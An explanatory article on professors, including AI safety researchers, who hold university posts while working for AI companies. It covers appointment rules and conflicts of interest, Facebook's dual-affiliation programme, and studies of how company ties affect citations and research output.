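# AI safety researchers who hold university and company posts at the same time

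## How a professor can also work for an AI company

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment, which means making systems do what people intend. Researchers do this work at universities, in non-profit institutes, in government, and at the companies that build the most capable models, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Some work in two of these places. A computer science professor may spend part of every week at a company, or work there full time for a year or two while the university holds the post open. Both arrangements are dual appointments, meaning that the professor keeps a university post while also working for a company. If the professor does both jobs in the same week, it is also a concurrent appointment.

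Before ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research laboratory FAIR let established academics keep their university posts at least part time so that they could go on teaching and training graduate students, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Facebook, as Meta was then called, ran a formal programme for this. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), cites a rough count by The Atlantic of at least 80 professors at four leading AI companies. That figure includes former professors who have given up their university posts, and it is not limited to safety researchers.

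A safety researcher might need a company partly for access to models. Anyone can study a released model by sending it questions and reading the answers, and companies run schemes to help academics do this. Two of them, Anthropic's *External Researcher Access Program* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for academic researchers*, appear in the references of *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to the most advanced AI. But questioning a released model isn't enough to find out how a dangerous habit arose during training, or what an unreleased model can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) groups what an outside tester needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. A company's employees will generally have more of all three than an outside tester does.

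The other part is computing power. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Morrisett, Patel and colleagues, 2019) gave this as a reason for the growth of concurrent appointments. Training a model like Google's BERT once on rented machines then cost tens of thousands of dollars, and few if any professors could get computing on that scale without aligning themselves with a company. BERT is tiny by current standards. According to The Harvard Crimson's *‘Hyped Just About Right’*, Harvard was building one of the largest clusters of AI processors in academia in 2024, while Meta had announced that it would buy 350,000 processors of the same type, probably for more than $10 billion. The largest academic computing commitment in US history is $457 million over ten years, for a facility at the University of Texas at Austin. *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari,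 Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single big data-centre company spends about that much in a matter of weeks. The article, which the consultancy BCG published, also puts industry's share of notable frontier models above 90%.

University researchers can run many safety experiments well on smaller models that anyone can download, and a Stanford doctoral student recently developed a well-regarded open model, Marin 32B. But a professor cannot easily work from a campus on the newest systems while a company is still building them.

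### What the university post involves

Tenure is a permanent appointment. A university can dismiss a tenured professor only on narrow grounds, such as serious misconduct or a financial emergency, and only after a formal procedure. Tenure is meant to let scholars pursue unpopular questions without fear of losing their jobs. As a side effect, a tenured professor on leave can try a company job with a secure university job to return to.

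A colleague can take over a professor's course much more easily than the supervision of a PhD student. A doctoral student in computing typically works for five years or more under one adviser, who helps choose the problem, often finds the money for the student's stipend, criticises drafts and later writes letters of recommendation. A student whose adviser becomes unavailable in the third year may have to change topic or start again with somebody who knows the subject less well. The arrangements for doctoral students are therefore usually the first thing to look at in any dual appointment.

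American universities have long let full-time professors do some expert work for others, customarily about a day a week. George Washington University's *One-Day-A-Week Rule Guidance* permits an average of one working day a week during the academic year, provided that the work does not interfere with university obligations. Harvard caps outside work at 20% of a professor's total professional effort, according to Berger and Brown's *Balancing the Professorial and Professional*. The University of California sets its limit in days, and UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* allows 39 for a professor on an academic-year appointment, which is roughly equivalent. Harry Lewis, a former dean of Harvard College, told Berger and Brown that outside positions can be "very hard to monitor", though he thought that people were generally good about following the rules.

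### Four arrangements

Consulting within the one-day allowance changes the least. The university keeps paying the professor's full salary, and the company pays the professor a fee under a private contract. Who owns the results depends on that contract and on what the professor has already promised the university. UT Austin's *Outside Professional Activities* advises consultants to have an agreement that defines the technical scope, the intellectual property commitments and the financial terms. The professor keeps all duties to students during the contract and returns to university work alone when it ends.

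In a concurrent appointment with a fixed split, the university makes the post part-time and pays for that share of the week, and the company pays for the rest. Such arrangements used to be fairly informal. Morrisett and colleagues interviewed senior people in universities, industry and government, and concluded that professors had usually consulted one day a week plus the summer, but that many appointments were now split evenly, or even four days at the company and one at the university, frequently with no end date. They acknowledged that they had no systematic data.

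The University of Texas at Austin has since written detailed rules for this kind of split, which took effect in May 2025. Under UT Austin's *External Employment Guidelines for Tenured Faculty*, a tenured professor may keep between 20% and 80% of the university post and combine it with an outside appointment, so that the two add up to one full-time job. The professor must write a mentoring plan covering every student and postdoctoral researcher, and the students, the department chair and the dean's office must all sign it. UT Austin's *External Appointments for Tenured Faculty* adds that a first-time applicant normally needs three consecutive years on the faculty and good annual reviews, and that each approval lasts two years at most. The number of terms is also limited, and a professor who reaches the limit must come back full time for two years, permanently reduce the tenured post, resign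 it, or ask to move to a different career track. A professor at Austin can therefore still work half-time indefinitely, the arrangement Morrisett and colleagues kept hearing about, but only by permanently giving up part of the post.

Ownership of research is harder to settle here than in consulting, since the professor may work on the same problem for both employers. Morrisett and colleagues describe several solutions in use. The company may automatically receive a free, non-exclusive licence to the professor's university work, the professor may keep company and university topics separate, or everybody may agree to put all of the work in the public domain. Students need to know which solution applies before they join a project, because a company's claim on the work could still apply after they graduate. Georgia Tech's *Guidance on External Joint Faculty Appointments* (2025) mainly covers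 appointments with national laboratories and federal agencies, but it illustrates the paperwork involved, which often includes an intellectual property agreement, a disclosure of outside activities, and a memorandum that may cover the home department, teaching load and mentoring. A complicated case can take eight to twelve weeks or longer.

Not every university will share a professor with a company. Stefano Ermon, an associate professor at Stanford, told The Information that the university dislikes such arrangements and wants people "100% committed to academia". Parekh reproduces the interview in *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers*.

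A leave of absence separates the two jobs more cleanly. The university stops paying the professor but keeps the post open. The company employs the professor full time, pays the whole salary, and normally owns the work under its standard employment contract. It can also require publication review, an internal check that research must pass before it becomes public. University duties formally stop, but doctoral students still need supervision from a colleague, a co-adviser or the absent professor in the evenings. Leave also has a time limit, at least formally. At UT Austin, a professor who wants a second year without pay must justify it fully, and the university's *Academic and Unpaid Time Off* warns against expecting an extension.

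When a professor's leave to work at a company ends, the professor either returns to the university or resigns. Julian Mestre, an associate professor at the University of Sydney, took a two-year research post at Meta under a temporary scheme for academics. In an interview that Meta (2021) published, he looked forward to bringing what he had learned back to his students. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher with tenure at the University of Illinois, took leave to work at Anthropic. In March 2026, Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced that he would leave Illinois that autumn and stay at the company.

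A professor who sits on a company's board or trust oversees the company instead of doing research for it. Directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. A trust here is a separate body with some power over the company, such as the power to choose directors. The university continues to pay a full salary, and the company or trust may pay a fee. The question of who owns research rarely arises, but a director learns confidential information that he or she may not repeat to students or put in a paper. Duties to students do not change. The seat ends when the term expires or the member resigns or is voted out.

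Professors sat on company boards long before AI companies existed. Guhan Subramanian of Harvard, a director of the car-parts company LKQ, told Berger and Brown that he uses its annual meeting to teach corporate law. Board service becomes a problem when the company also does business with the university. The University of Texas System's *Procedure for Managing Conflicts of Interest* requires senior approval of a management plan when an employee serves on the board of a company that sponsors research at the university or licenses its inventions.

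### Two kinds of conflict

Universities distinguish between a conflict of interest and a conflict of commitment, and people outside universities tend to run the two together.

A conflict of interest exists when a personal stake could bias a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. If a professor owns shares in one AI company and a conference asks her to review a paper from its main rival, she has a conflict even if she is scrupulously fair, because the rival's researchers cannot know that she is. Morrisett and colleagues mention this case, and also that of a speaker at an academic meeting whose audience cannot tell whether they are hearing a scholar or a company representative. They note that the computing field asks authors to disclose much less about their finances than the leading medical journals do.

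A conflict of commitment is about time and loyalty. A professor who advises a company without pay, owns none of its shares, and cancels a month of meetings with his doctoral students before a product launch has a conflict of commitment but may well have no conflict of interest. The University of Iowa's *The Principle of Conflict of Commitment* requires staff to tell their department head about outside activities that may unduly interfere with their university work. The head must then find a way to protect that work. The outside activity need not be paid or even professional.

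Conflicts of commitment and financial conflicts of interest also need different remedies. Limiting outside work to one day a week addresses the conflict of commitment but does almost nothing about the conflict of interest, since one day's consulting can come with a lot of stock. Full leave leaves little conflict of commitment, because the professor owes the university no hours, but the financial stake is at its largest. The two conflicts can merge when doctoral students are involved. Morrisett and colleagues had heard of students who did not work on company-related problems and quietly complained that they saw too little of their adviser, and of others who chose company-related problems to get more of the adviser's time. They acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal, but it is easy to believe.

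### What each side gets

Company posts attract professors with access to models and processors, and with pay. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US census data on employment and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, the earnings of the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars, while those of the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew from about $0.3 million a year to about $1.5 million. A typical safety researcher would see a smaller difference, but the professors companies try hardest to hire are often in this top group.

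The company gets the professor's expertise and reputation. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, observes that an academic recruit keeps some of the authority of an outside expert. In an example from outside AI, the coal company Peabody Energy paid the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe nearly half a million dollars to lead its case against a climate regulation. Two of his Harvard colleagues wrote that nobody would have taken the arguments seriously without his name on them, and Tribe replied that he took them very seriously. A company that employs a professor for half the week or more also gets an early look at the professor's students, whom it may well want to hire.

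The university loses the most in the short run, and it agrees mainly because it would otherwise lose the professor altogether. "Having half a faculty member is better than having zero", Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told UIDP, an organisation for partnerships between universities and industry. It is often hard to tell from outside whether the university actually has half of the professor's time. Tiku writes that academics who take jobs at technology giants often keep their ties with academia, but all four of her examples were on leave rather than dividing their week between the two. One was the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who was joining OpenAI's safety division.

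The phrase "part time" adds to the confusion, because people use it for professors who are on full leave, and because the part-time job may be the university one. Shawndra Hill, whom Meta presented in 2021 as an example of balancing industry and academia, was a manager at Meta and a part-time senior lecturer at Columbia. When the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo joined Meta in July 2026, it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching or go fully on leave, according to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. A job title or a line on a personal web page is not enough to settle such a question, which requires the university's record of the appointment or a plain statement from the professor about who pays for which days.

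## Facebook's programme of shared professors, 2013 to 2025

Facebook agreed to let Yann LeCun run its new research laboratory from New York while staying part-time at New York University, where he had taught since 2003. LeCun is best known for the convolutional neural network, a design that lets computers recognise images. He described how the arrangement came about when it began, in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, of which he was the founding director. Facebook first came to him for advice, then asked whether he would join. He answered that he was happy at NYU and saw himself as an academic in the long term. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wanted a laboratory with very ambitious goals, and LeCun told him that he would leave neither NYU nor New York.

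LeCun gave up the directorship of the centre. He kept his teaching and his university laboratory, with its students and postdoctoral researchers, and expected to shift its work from applications towards basic principles. Facebook's office was just up the street. In 2013 he gave no figure for how he would divide his time, but by 2018 he was spending 80% of it at the company, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*. That left about one day a week for NYU, which is as much time as professors are customarily allowed for outside work.

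The laboratory, FAIR, had 40 members when Fortune (2015) described it and about 170 by July 2018. LeCun stopped running it in early 2018 and became Facebook's chief AI scientist. Quartz reported that he would go on teaching at NYU. By then Facebook was offering other professors similar terms, which it called "dual affiliation". The typical split was 80% at Facebook and 20% at the university, according to a New York Times report by Cade Metz that Low (2018) reproduces in *Is Tech's Insatiable Demand For Artificial Intelligence Talent Bad For It's Future?*.

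Facebook built this programme for AI research in general, not safety. Its professors worked on computer vision, robotics and language. But the company and its critics argued publicly about the terms of the shared posts, and most of the issues they raised would apply equally to a safety researcher.

### The expansion of 2018

In July 2018 Facebook (2018) announced or confirmed five senior appointments of professors who would keep their university posts.

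| Professor | University | Facebook laboratory | Field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jessica Hodgins | Carnegie Mellon | Pittsburgh (head) | Computer graphics, human motion |
| Abhinav Gupta | Carnegie Mellon | Pittsburgh | Visual and robot learning |
| Luke Zettlemoyer | Washington | Seattle | Language |
| Andrea Vedaldi | Oxford | London | Computer vision |
| Jitendra Malik | UC Berkeley | Menlo Park (head) | Computer vision |

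The announcement also named eight researchers who already split their time this way: LeCun and Rob Fergus at NYU, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra at Georgia Tech, Joelle Pineau at McGill, and one each at Montréal, University College London and Tel Aviv. It named thirteen in all, which fits Axios's count of "at least a dozen" later that year, though Facebook did not present its list as complete.

LeCun told reporters that Facebook took only one or two people from each university, to avoid disrupting their departments. "We are careful; we don't hire five people from the same university," he said, according to the Seattle technology site GeekWire. The list supports his claim for FAIR, as no university appears more than twice. The company as a whole exceeded that limit at Carnegie Mellon University, which mentioned in its announcement that a third member of its robotics faculty, Yaser Sheikh, had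 divided his time between the campus and Facebook since 2015. Sheikh directed a different Facebook laboratory.

Facebook also tried to hire more professors than it did. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, accused the company of pursuing the University of Washington's entire faculty in natural language processing. He asked in an email to GeekWire whether Facebook's motto had become "Move fast, and break academia". Etzioni was competing for the same people and had just lost Zettlemoyer to Facebook. But Metz's reporting gives his accusation some support. Facebook had approached several prominent researchers in Seattle, including a roboticist who did not know why the company was interested in his field. Two of Zettlemoyer's colleagues, Noah Smith and Yejin Choi, had offers from multiple internet companies but went to the Allen Institute for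 a small fraction of the money. If some of those offers came from Facebook, it hired as few people in Seattle as it did partly because others turned it down.

As part of the programme, Facebook promised "millions in funding" to the universities from which it had hired, and argued that professors would spend less time raising money and more with their students. Several of Vedaldi's doctoral students at Oxford were to receive Facebook scholarships. In France, the company raised the number of doctoral students it supported through FAIR's Paris laboratory from 15 to 40, and paid for ten servers at public institutions. Berkeley's AI laboratory also received funding. Facebook AI later described a five-year programme there of up to eight joint projects a year, each involving a graduate student, the student's adviser and a Facebook researcher.

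Facebook was not the only company to pay in this way. When DeepMind, by then part of Google, recruited seven Oxford academics in 2014, three of them remained professors, and Google gave their departments a "significant seven-figure sum", according to Matthews (2018), in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?*

Such payments compensate a department for lost time, but they may also make it more careful about what it says. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told Matthews that he would probably never criticise a particular company in public unless it was doing something really bad, because any one grievance was usually part of a bigger relationship. He was talking about companies in general, and he acknowledged that the movement of staff between universities and industry creates "somewhat of a conflict of interest". A university with safety researchers on its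 faculty has more to lose from this reluctance to criticise companies than one with only roboticists.

LeCun told reporters that Facebook was "not too possessive about IP", so that work could pass between a professor's two laboratories, and that it never used its patents to stop others from using the technology. GeekWire quoted him as calling this an advertised policy. It would have spared professors much of the usual trouble over ownership of intellectual property, but a student who wanted to found a company on joint work would still have needed Facebook's contract with the university.

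### "You Cannot Serve Two Masters"

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and two other computer science professors criticised the programme in a 2018 blog post. They argued, in Axios's summary, that dual affiliation harms students and holds back research and innovation. Other academics had been making similar complaints for months, and LeCun had answered them in a post in May and at a press briefing in July. His replies were therefore mostly to those earlier critics, but they address the same three points.

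Shared posts harm students largely by reducing the time professors have for them. Etzioni believed that Facebook originally offered to take 80% of the Washington professors' time, which he thought would not have left enough for their educational duties. Moore told Matthews that professors work with five to ten graduate students. A professor who meets eight students for an hour each per week spends a full eight-hour day on those meetings, before teaching a class, reading a draft or sitting on a committee. Dan Weld, another Washington computer scientist, raised a longer-term worry. He said that companies were "eating the seed corn", since a field that loses its professors cannot train the next generation.

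LeCun replied that Facebook made it easy for professors to continue "sizeable research and teaching activities" in their university laboratories, and that it had opened offices near universities for this reason. According to GeekWire, he added that FAIR's own laboratories housed resident graduate students. Brackett's *Facebook opens A.I. research labs in Seattle and Pittsburgh* quotes the same post, in which he argued that experience in industry makes professors better for their students, and that part-time appointments are common in medicine, law and business. The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because a professor of surgery who operates in a teaching hospital has students in the room, while a computer scientist at a company may have one or two of hers there, if the company has given them places, and the rest are on campus.

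He also replied that Facebook had no interest in damaging the universities, because it wanted to hire their graduates. "That would be stupid if by establishing ourselves there, we kill the pipeline," he told Fortune. That interest protects students as a group more than it protects any one student, because the company loses almost nothing if one thesis on a subject it does not care about takes two years longer. The argument is also weaker for the industry as a whole. Ed Lazowska, the Washington computer scientist who preferred half a faculty member to none, called the hiring of professors a tragedy of the commons, meaning that each company gains from its own hires while all of them share the eventual shortage of new experts.

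Apart from LeCun, Malik is the best-documented example on the company's side. He kept a part-time affiliation with Berkeley to advise students but spent most of his time at Facebook. He told Axios that he did not feel guilty: "I feel like I have paid my dues to academia." That is reasonable after a long career at Berkeley, but he was also conceding that the university now got less of his time. In these exchanges, neither LeCun nor his critics gave figures on how often such professors' students saw their advisers or how long they took to finish, so both sides relied on plausible reasoning about the effect on students.

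Research direction is the part of the argument that matters most for safety. Simon DeDeo, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Axios that a university researcher might ask how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might ask whether people who post sad things use the product for longer. Etzioni said more generally that an industrial laboratory is also "accountable to the corporation".

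Malik answered that researchers at FAIR set their own agendas based on their interests, and that the company did not stop them from publishing results that reflected badly on it. Robotics is fairly good evidence for the first claim. In 2013 LeCun had named it as something he worked on at NYU and could not do in industry. Five years later Facebook was opening a robotics laboratory in Pittsburgh, with no definite product in mind. LeCun told Fortune that many of the best AI researchers worked with robots in some way, and that avoiding robotics would mean "shutting ourselves off from talented researchers". At that time, the professors and the company were evidently influencing each other's agendas.

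The programme mostly steered students towards Facebook's interests. Facebook said it would support doctoral students who either worked with its researchers or studied "topics of interest to FAIR" under their own professors. Such a scheme can influence what students study without forbidding any topic, because students who need a stipend can see which topics are funded.

Malik's second claim, about unwelcome results, is harder to assess. He had been at Facebook for less than a year, and computer vision rarely produces findings that embarrass a social network. Research in another part of the company already had. In 2014 researchers from Facebook and Cornell caused a public outcry by publishing a study in which they had altered what more than 600,000 users saw to find out whether emotions spread online. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic who collaborated with Facebook until 2015, told Matthews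 that the company then "clamped down hard on anything being published". Kogan is not a neutral witness, because he later became notorious for passing Facebook users' data to the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. But if he is right, Facebook became less open about subjects where research had hurt it. Safety researchers look for ways a company's systems fail or cause harm, so they would run into such a limit far sooner than a specialist in image recognition.

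The claim that dual affiliation slows innovation is the hardest to assess. It could do so if a professor's ideas and students went to a single company, which worried Lazowska. "The university must be a Switzerland," he said in Metz's report, meaning that every company should have an equal chance to work with the faculty and hire the students. LeCun answered that industry makes some advances possible that would be difficult at a university, and that Facebook shared them. It did not put professors "behind a wall of non-disclosure agreements", he wrote in the post that Brackett quotes. Whether such professors do better or worse research is partly an empirical question, which Yue (2023) later studied statistically.

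### What would have happened otherwise

LeCun compared dual affiliation with losing professors altogether, while his critics compared it with having them at the university full time. LeCun's example was Uber, which in 2015 hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre in what he said "was seen as kind of a takeover". Moore had reason to make the same comparison as LeCun. He told Matthews that his school, with a faculty of around 200, lost 10 to 15 people a year to industry and got about five back. He welcomed Facebook's Pittsburgh laboratory, and called it "even better" that Hodgins and Gupta would continue to work at the university.

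The critics' comparison looks right for at least two of the professors. LeCun had refused to leave NYU. Zettlemoyer had turned down a Google offer of three times his university salary of about $180,000 so that he could keep his post, and had taken a part-time position at the Allen Institute instead. Both joined Facebook because its offer let them keep their university posts, so it probably took time from their universities that a full-time offer would not have. For professors who were going to leave anyway, LeCun's comparison is fair, and the university gained a day a week. Nobody has shown how many of the thirteen belonged to each group.

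Some institutions refused joint appointments entirely. Martin Stratmann, then president of the Max Planck Society, Germany's large network for basic research, told Matthews that the society did not allow them because it wanted to set its own rules and had its own ethics councils. Etzioni proposed a 50/50 split of researchers' time, instead of 80/20, as a compromise. The Allen Institute already had a similar arrangement with Smith and Choi, who could spend half their time at the university and collaborate with a wide range of companies.

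An even split gives a professor two and a half days a week on campus instead of one, which is enough to teach a course and see a group of students regularly. It also makes it harder to treat the university as the side job. Limiting hours does not remove the conflict of interest, though, and a professor who works half-time for a company is no freer to publish a result that the company dislikes. Etzioni's own institute avoided much of that problem because it was a non-profit, not because of the split. Axios reported that every critic it interviewed would have preferred companies simply to pay for more academic research, through endowed chairs, fellowships and grants.

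Half-time posts did catch on in at least one place. *The Industrialization of Academic Research* (2026) recounts a talk in which Marcia McNutt, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, called for new connections between universities and industry. She highlighted Washington's computer science department, where a large share of the faculty had held half-time appointments. Professors in the same department had warned about the seed corn in 2018.

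LeCun continued to defend Facebook's model. When RSIP Vision's *ECCV 2020 Daily* (2020) put his view to another computer vision researcher, the researcher said that dual affiliation was positive overall but needed to evolve so that universities could continue to function "in a fair and reasonable way". The researcher had no solution to offer, and pointed out that traditional funding for basic research had become harder to get.

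### The end of the old FAIR

Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, and by 2025 its approach to AI had changed greatly, as Smith (2025) describes in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang. Llama 4, Meta's large language model, had disappointed, and Zuckerberg wanted products quickly. LeCun was saying publicly that language models would never reason and plan as humans do. Former employees told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death". In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, and in November the Financial Times reported that LeCun planned to leave and start his own company.

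Other companies changed too. In March 2025 the computer scientist David Bau (2025) wrote that all the big industrial AI laboratories had "turned on a dime". He said that researchers who had recently been free to speak, collaborate and choose their direction now had to keep secrets and work on whatever directly created economic value. Bau, who had spent 20 years in industry and enjoyed it, described this as the job and did not think the companies were doing anything wrong.

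Facebook could withdraw nearly everything it promised in 2018. The freedom to set an agenda, the openness about publishing, the relaxed attitude to intellectual property and the limit of one or two hires per university were all policies that executives announced in a blog post or at a press briefing. Individual professors may have had some of these terms in their contracts, and a university could keep any grant it had already received. But Facebook promised "millions" without a schedule of payments, and its plan for up to eight projects a year at Berkeley set no minimum.

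The promises perhaps rested more on self-interest than goodwill, since LeCun was frank that openness was good business. He told The Next Web (2020) that a company which forbade the best scientists to talk about their work could not hire them. He was not worried about rivals copying the results, because another company would find it hard to use them to compete directly with Facebook. Both points were sensible in 2020, but the second became unreliable once companies began to sell access to the models themselves, since a rival could then turn a published method into a competing product. Enormous pay packages may also persuade some researchers to accept secrecy, which would weaken the first point. A professor who joined in 2018 for the freedom to publish depended on Facebook continuing to make its money in the same way.

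The university posts did not depend on Meta. LeCun left the company in 2025, and Dartmouth's short biography, *Yann LeCun*, lists him as executive chairman of his new company, AMI Labs, and still a professor at NYU. He had insisted on keeping the NYU post in 2013, before the programme existed. Meta was still looking for professors in 2026. *Visiting Faculty, AI and Systems Co-design Team*, a Meta job advertisement that was online that August, requires applicants to hold a tenured or tenure-track post and includes publishing results outside the company among the duties.

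## What the papers of 3,965 dual-affiliated researchers show

LeCun and his critics relied mostly on plausible reasoning when they argued about whether a company post improves a professor's research. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) provides data on part of that dispute. Daniel Yue, then a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, collected the publications of 3,965 AI researchers who had each listed both a university and a company on the same paper. He compared the papers each person wrote with a company team to those the same person wrote with a university team that year. The company papers received more citations and tended to be on different subjects.

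His opening example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who took leave from the University of Toronto to work at Google. In 2015 Hinton and two colleagues there released a paper on distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a large one. Researchers at Cornell had developed the basic idea nearly a decade earlier. Google had the speech and image data, and the computing power, to show that it worked on large neural networks. The company also had a commercial reason to care, since smaller models can run on phones. A conference rejected the paper and it never formally appeared anywhere, but by May 2023 it had more than 14,000 citations. (It is missing from Yue's own data, which leave out preprints.)

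### How the comparison works

Yue listed everyone who had published at 16 leading AI conferences and searched their other publications too. He counted an author as dual-affiliated for a given year if they listed both a company and a university on one paper that year. He gathered everything else the author published that year, leaving out papers with more than ten authors or more than two dual-affiliated ones. This produced 77,847 entries, each pairing a paper with a researcher. A paper by two dual-affiliated people appears twice, so there are about 62,000 distinct papers. He counted citations over the first five years after publication, so the main analysis uses only 47,411 entries, all from before 2018.

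This definition of a dual-affiliated researcher is much broader than Facebook's programme. The median researcher in the sample had one paper listing both affiliations. On average, people first listed two affiliations about eight years after they began publishing. So the sample includes professors with standing arrangements like LeCun's, but probably also doctoral students on company internships and people who changed jobs during a project.

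At the leading conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for papers without it. But companies hire researchers whose papers already attract many citations. If Google hired only people who average 100 citations a paper, its papers would average about 100 even if Google contributed nothing. Comparing two papers by the same person removes this selection effect, and using papers from the same year also addresses the possibility that companies hire people just as their work is starting to attract more citations.

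Joelle Pineau, who worked for both McGill and Facebook, is an example. In 2018 she published a paper with industry colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. She published others with only university co-authors, on adapting cancer treatment in mice, controlling a smart wheelchair, and ethical problems in conversational systems. These papers are too recent for the citation analysis. A Financial Times article that Yue quotes said that Google, Samsung and Huawei funded healthcare projects of hers at McGill, and that she had given up teaching. Yue measures company involvement by the authors' affiliations, so a paper that a company only funded counts as a university paper.

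### How much of the gap is left

Among the dual-affiliated researchers, papers averaged 24 citations without company involvement and 41 with it before further adjustment, so limiting the comparison to this group had already removed most of the original gap. When Yue compared papers by the same researcher in the same year, and adjusted for the university and the co-authors' experience, the advantage fell to between 12% and 44%, measured in citations relative to the average for a paper's field and year. The statistical model that produced the 12% estimate gives less weight to a few very highly cited papers than the one that produced the 44% estimate. He points out that even the middle of the range is large, since other researchers found that winning a prestigious Howard Hughes medical research award raised citations by about 30%.

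The range also compares two extremes, a paper with only company authors and one with only university authors. Only 5% of the entries had all their authors at companies. Under the more conservative model, papers with any company involvement had an advantage of about 6% over papers with none. A professor who adds a couple of company colleagues to a project should probably expect something closer to that 6%.

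The advantage was larger among the most cited papers. It was about 16% at the 90th percentile of citations and 7% at the 10th. An all-company paper was 54% more likely to be in the top 5% and 64% more likely to be in the top 1%, though the latter increase was only from about 1.2% to about 2%.

Yue calls the main result a conditional correlation because researchers may choose which ideas to take to the company. He replies that they would take their best ideas there only if the company's resources made good ideas better, which is the effect he is arguing for. But he overlooks other explanations. A professor may put her best ideas into company work simply because she spends four days a week there, and some of her university papers will be first attempts by new doctoral students.

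His further checks shrink the estimate. Adjusting for co-authors' experience lowers it from 15.7% to 12.5%. It is 10.8% among papers where the researcher had worked with at least one co-author before. Where all the co-authors were previous collaborators, it is 6%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in that smaller sample. Comparing only papers from the same conference or journal also lowers it to about 6%, although the advantage in reaching the top 1% remains. However, if ideas from the company improve a professor's university papers, the comparison understates what the company contributes.

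The study became the first chapter of Yue's Harvard dissertation, *Essays on Open Science and Open Software in Firm Innovation* (2024), which repeats the positive finding. After moving to Georgia Tech, Yue posted a CV in August 2024 that still lists the study as a working paper in preparation for a journal.

### Resources against constraints

Yue explains the result with a simple model. A researcher has several project ideas, each with a scientific value and a value to the company. At a university she picks the idea with the highest scientific value. At a company she picks the one worth most to the company, but its data, engineers and computing power then multiply the scientific value of whatever she does. Suppose that this multiplier is 1.5 at the company and 1 at the university, and that she has these three ideas, with invented scores:

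| Idea | Scientific value | Value to the company | Result at the university | Result at the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: test whether a popular kind of system fails dangerously | 10 | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| B: shrink a large model to fit on a phone | 8 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| C: predict clicks on advertisements | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.5 |

At the university she chooses A and produces a paper worth 10. At the company she chooses B and produces one worth 12, so the company paper is better science even though she passed over the best idea. This holds as long as the multiplier is above 1.25, which is 10 divided by 8. Without idea B she would choose C at the company, and the multiplier would have to exceed 3.3 for the company paper to be better. If the company valued A most, she would do the best project with the best equipment, and the paper would be worth 15. The model predicts the largest gains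 among the very best papers because of cases like this last one.

The data fit two more of the model's predictions: that richer companies have a bigger effect, and that company papers lean towards the company's interests. A company with one standard deviation more research output than average added roughly 19 percentage points to the citation advantage. But Yue measures a company's resources by how much it published that year, which also reflects how freely it let its researchers publish.

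All-company papers were 53% less likely to be in medicine, 74% less likely to be in biochemistry and 10% less likely to be in physics, and more likely to be in computer science or engineering. Yue concludes that governments should fund research on subjects that matter to society but not to companies, instead of giving all AI researchers more computing power. By the same reasoning, governments should fund work on safety questions that no company has a commercial reason to study.

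A concurrent appointment looks rather good in this model because the professor can do B at the company and A on campus. AI researchers told Yue that people with two affiliations carefully manage which projects belong where because they worry about companies interfering with their university ideas. But the model doesn't limit the professor's time, and a professor who spends 80% of the week at the company has one day left for A.

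### Researchers who move to industry

Studies of researchers who leave universities for companies report less favorable results. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) compared researchers who switched to industry with similar researchers who stayed, and found that those who switched gained citations only temporarily. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and other co-authors, 2025) found that research tended to become less novel and have less impact after the move. Young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave.

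Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, linked the publications of about 150,000 computer science researchers to their job histories. They first asked whether publishing a paper causes people to move to large technology companies. ICLR, a leading AI conference, makes rejected papers and referees' scores public, and its decisions on borderline papers are fairly unpredictable. They could therefore compare people whose first submission was accepted with similar people whose equally well-rated submission was rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was strongest for students and postdoctoral researchers and much smaller for established academics, at about 2 points.

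They then compared people who moved to the six companies with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, those at the companies were publishing about 57% fewer papers, with 46% fewer in AI and 65% fewer in other areas of computer science. The authors estimate that these moves result in about 1,050 fewer AI papers a year, but they treat this number cautiously because people may publish unusually heavily just before a move to get hired. Yet the company researchers became more likely to write a highly cited AI paper, and less likely to write a highly cited paper on anything else.

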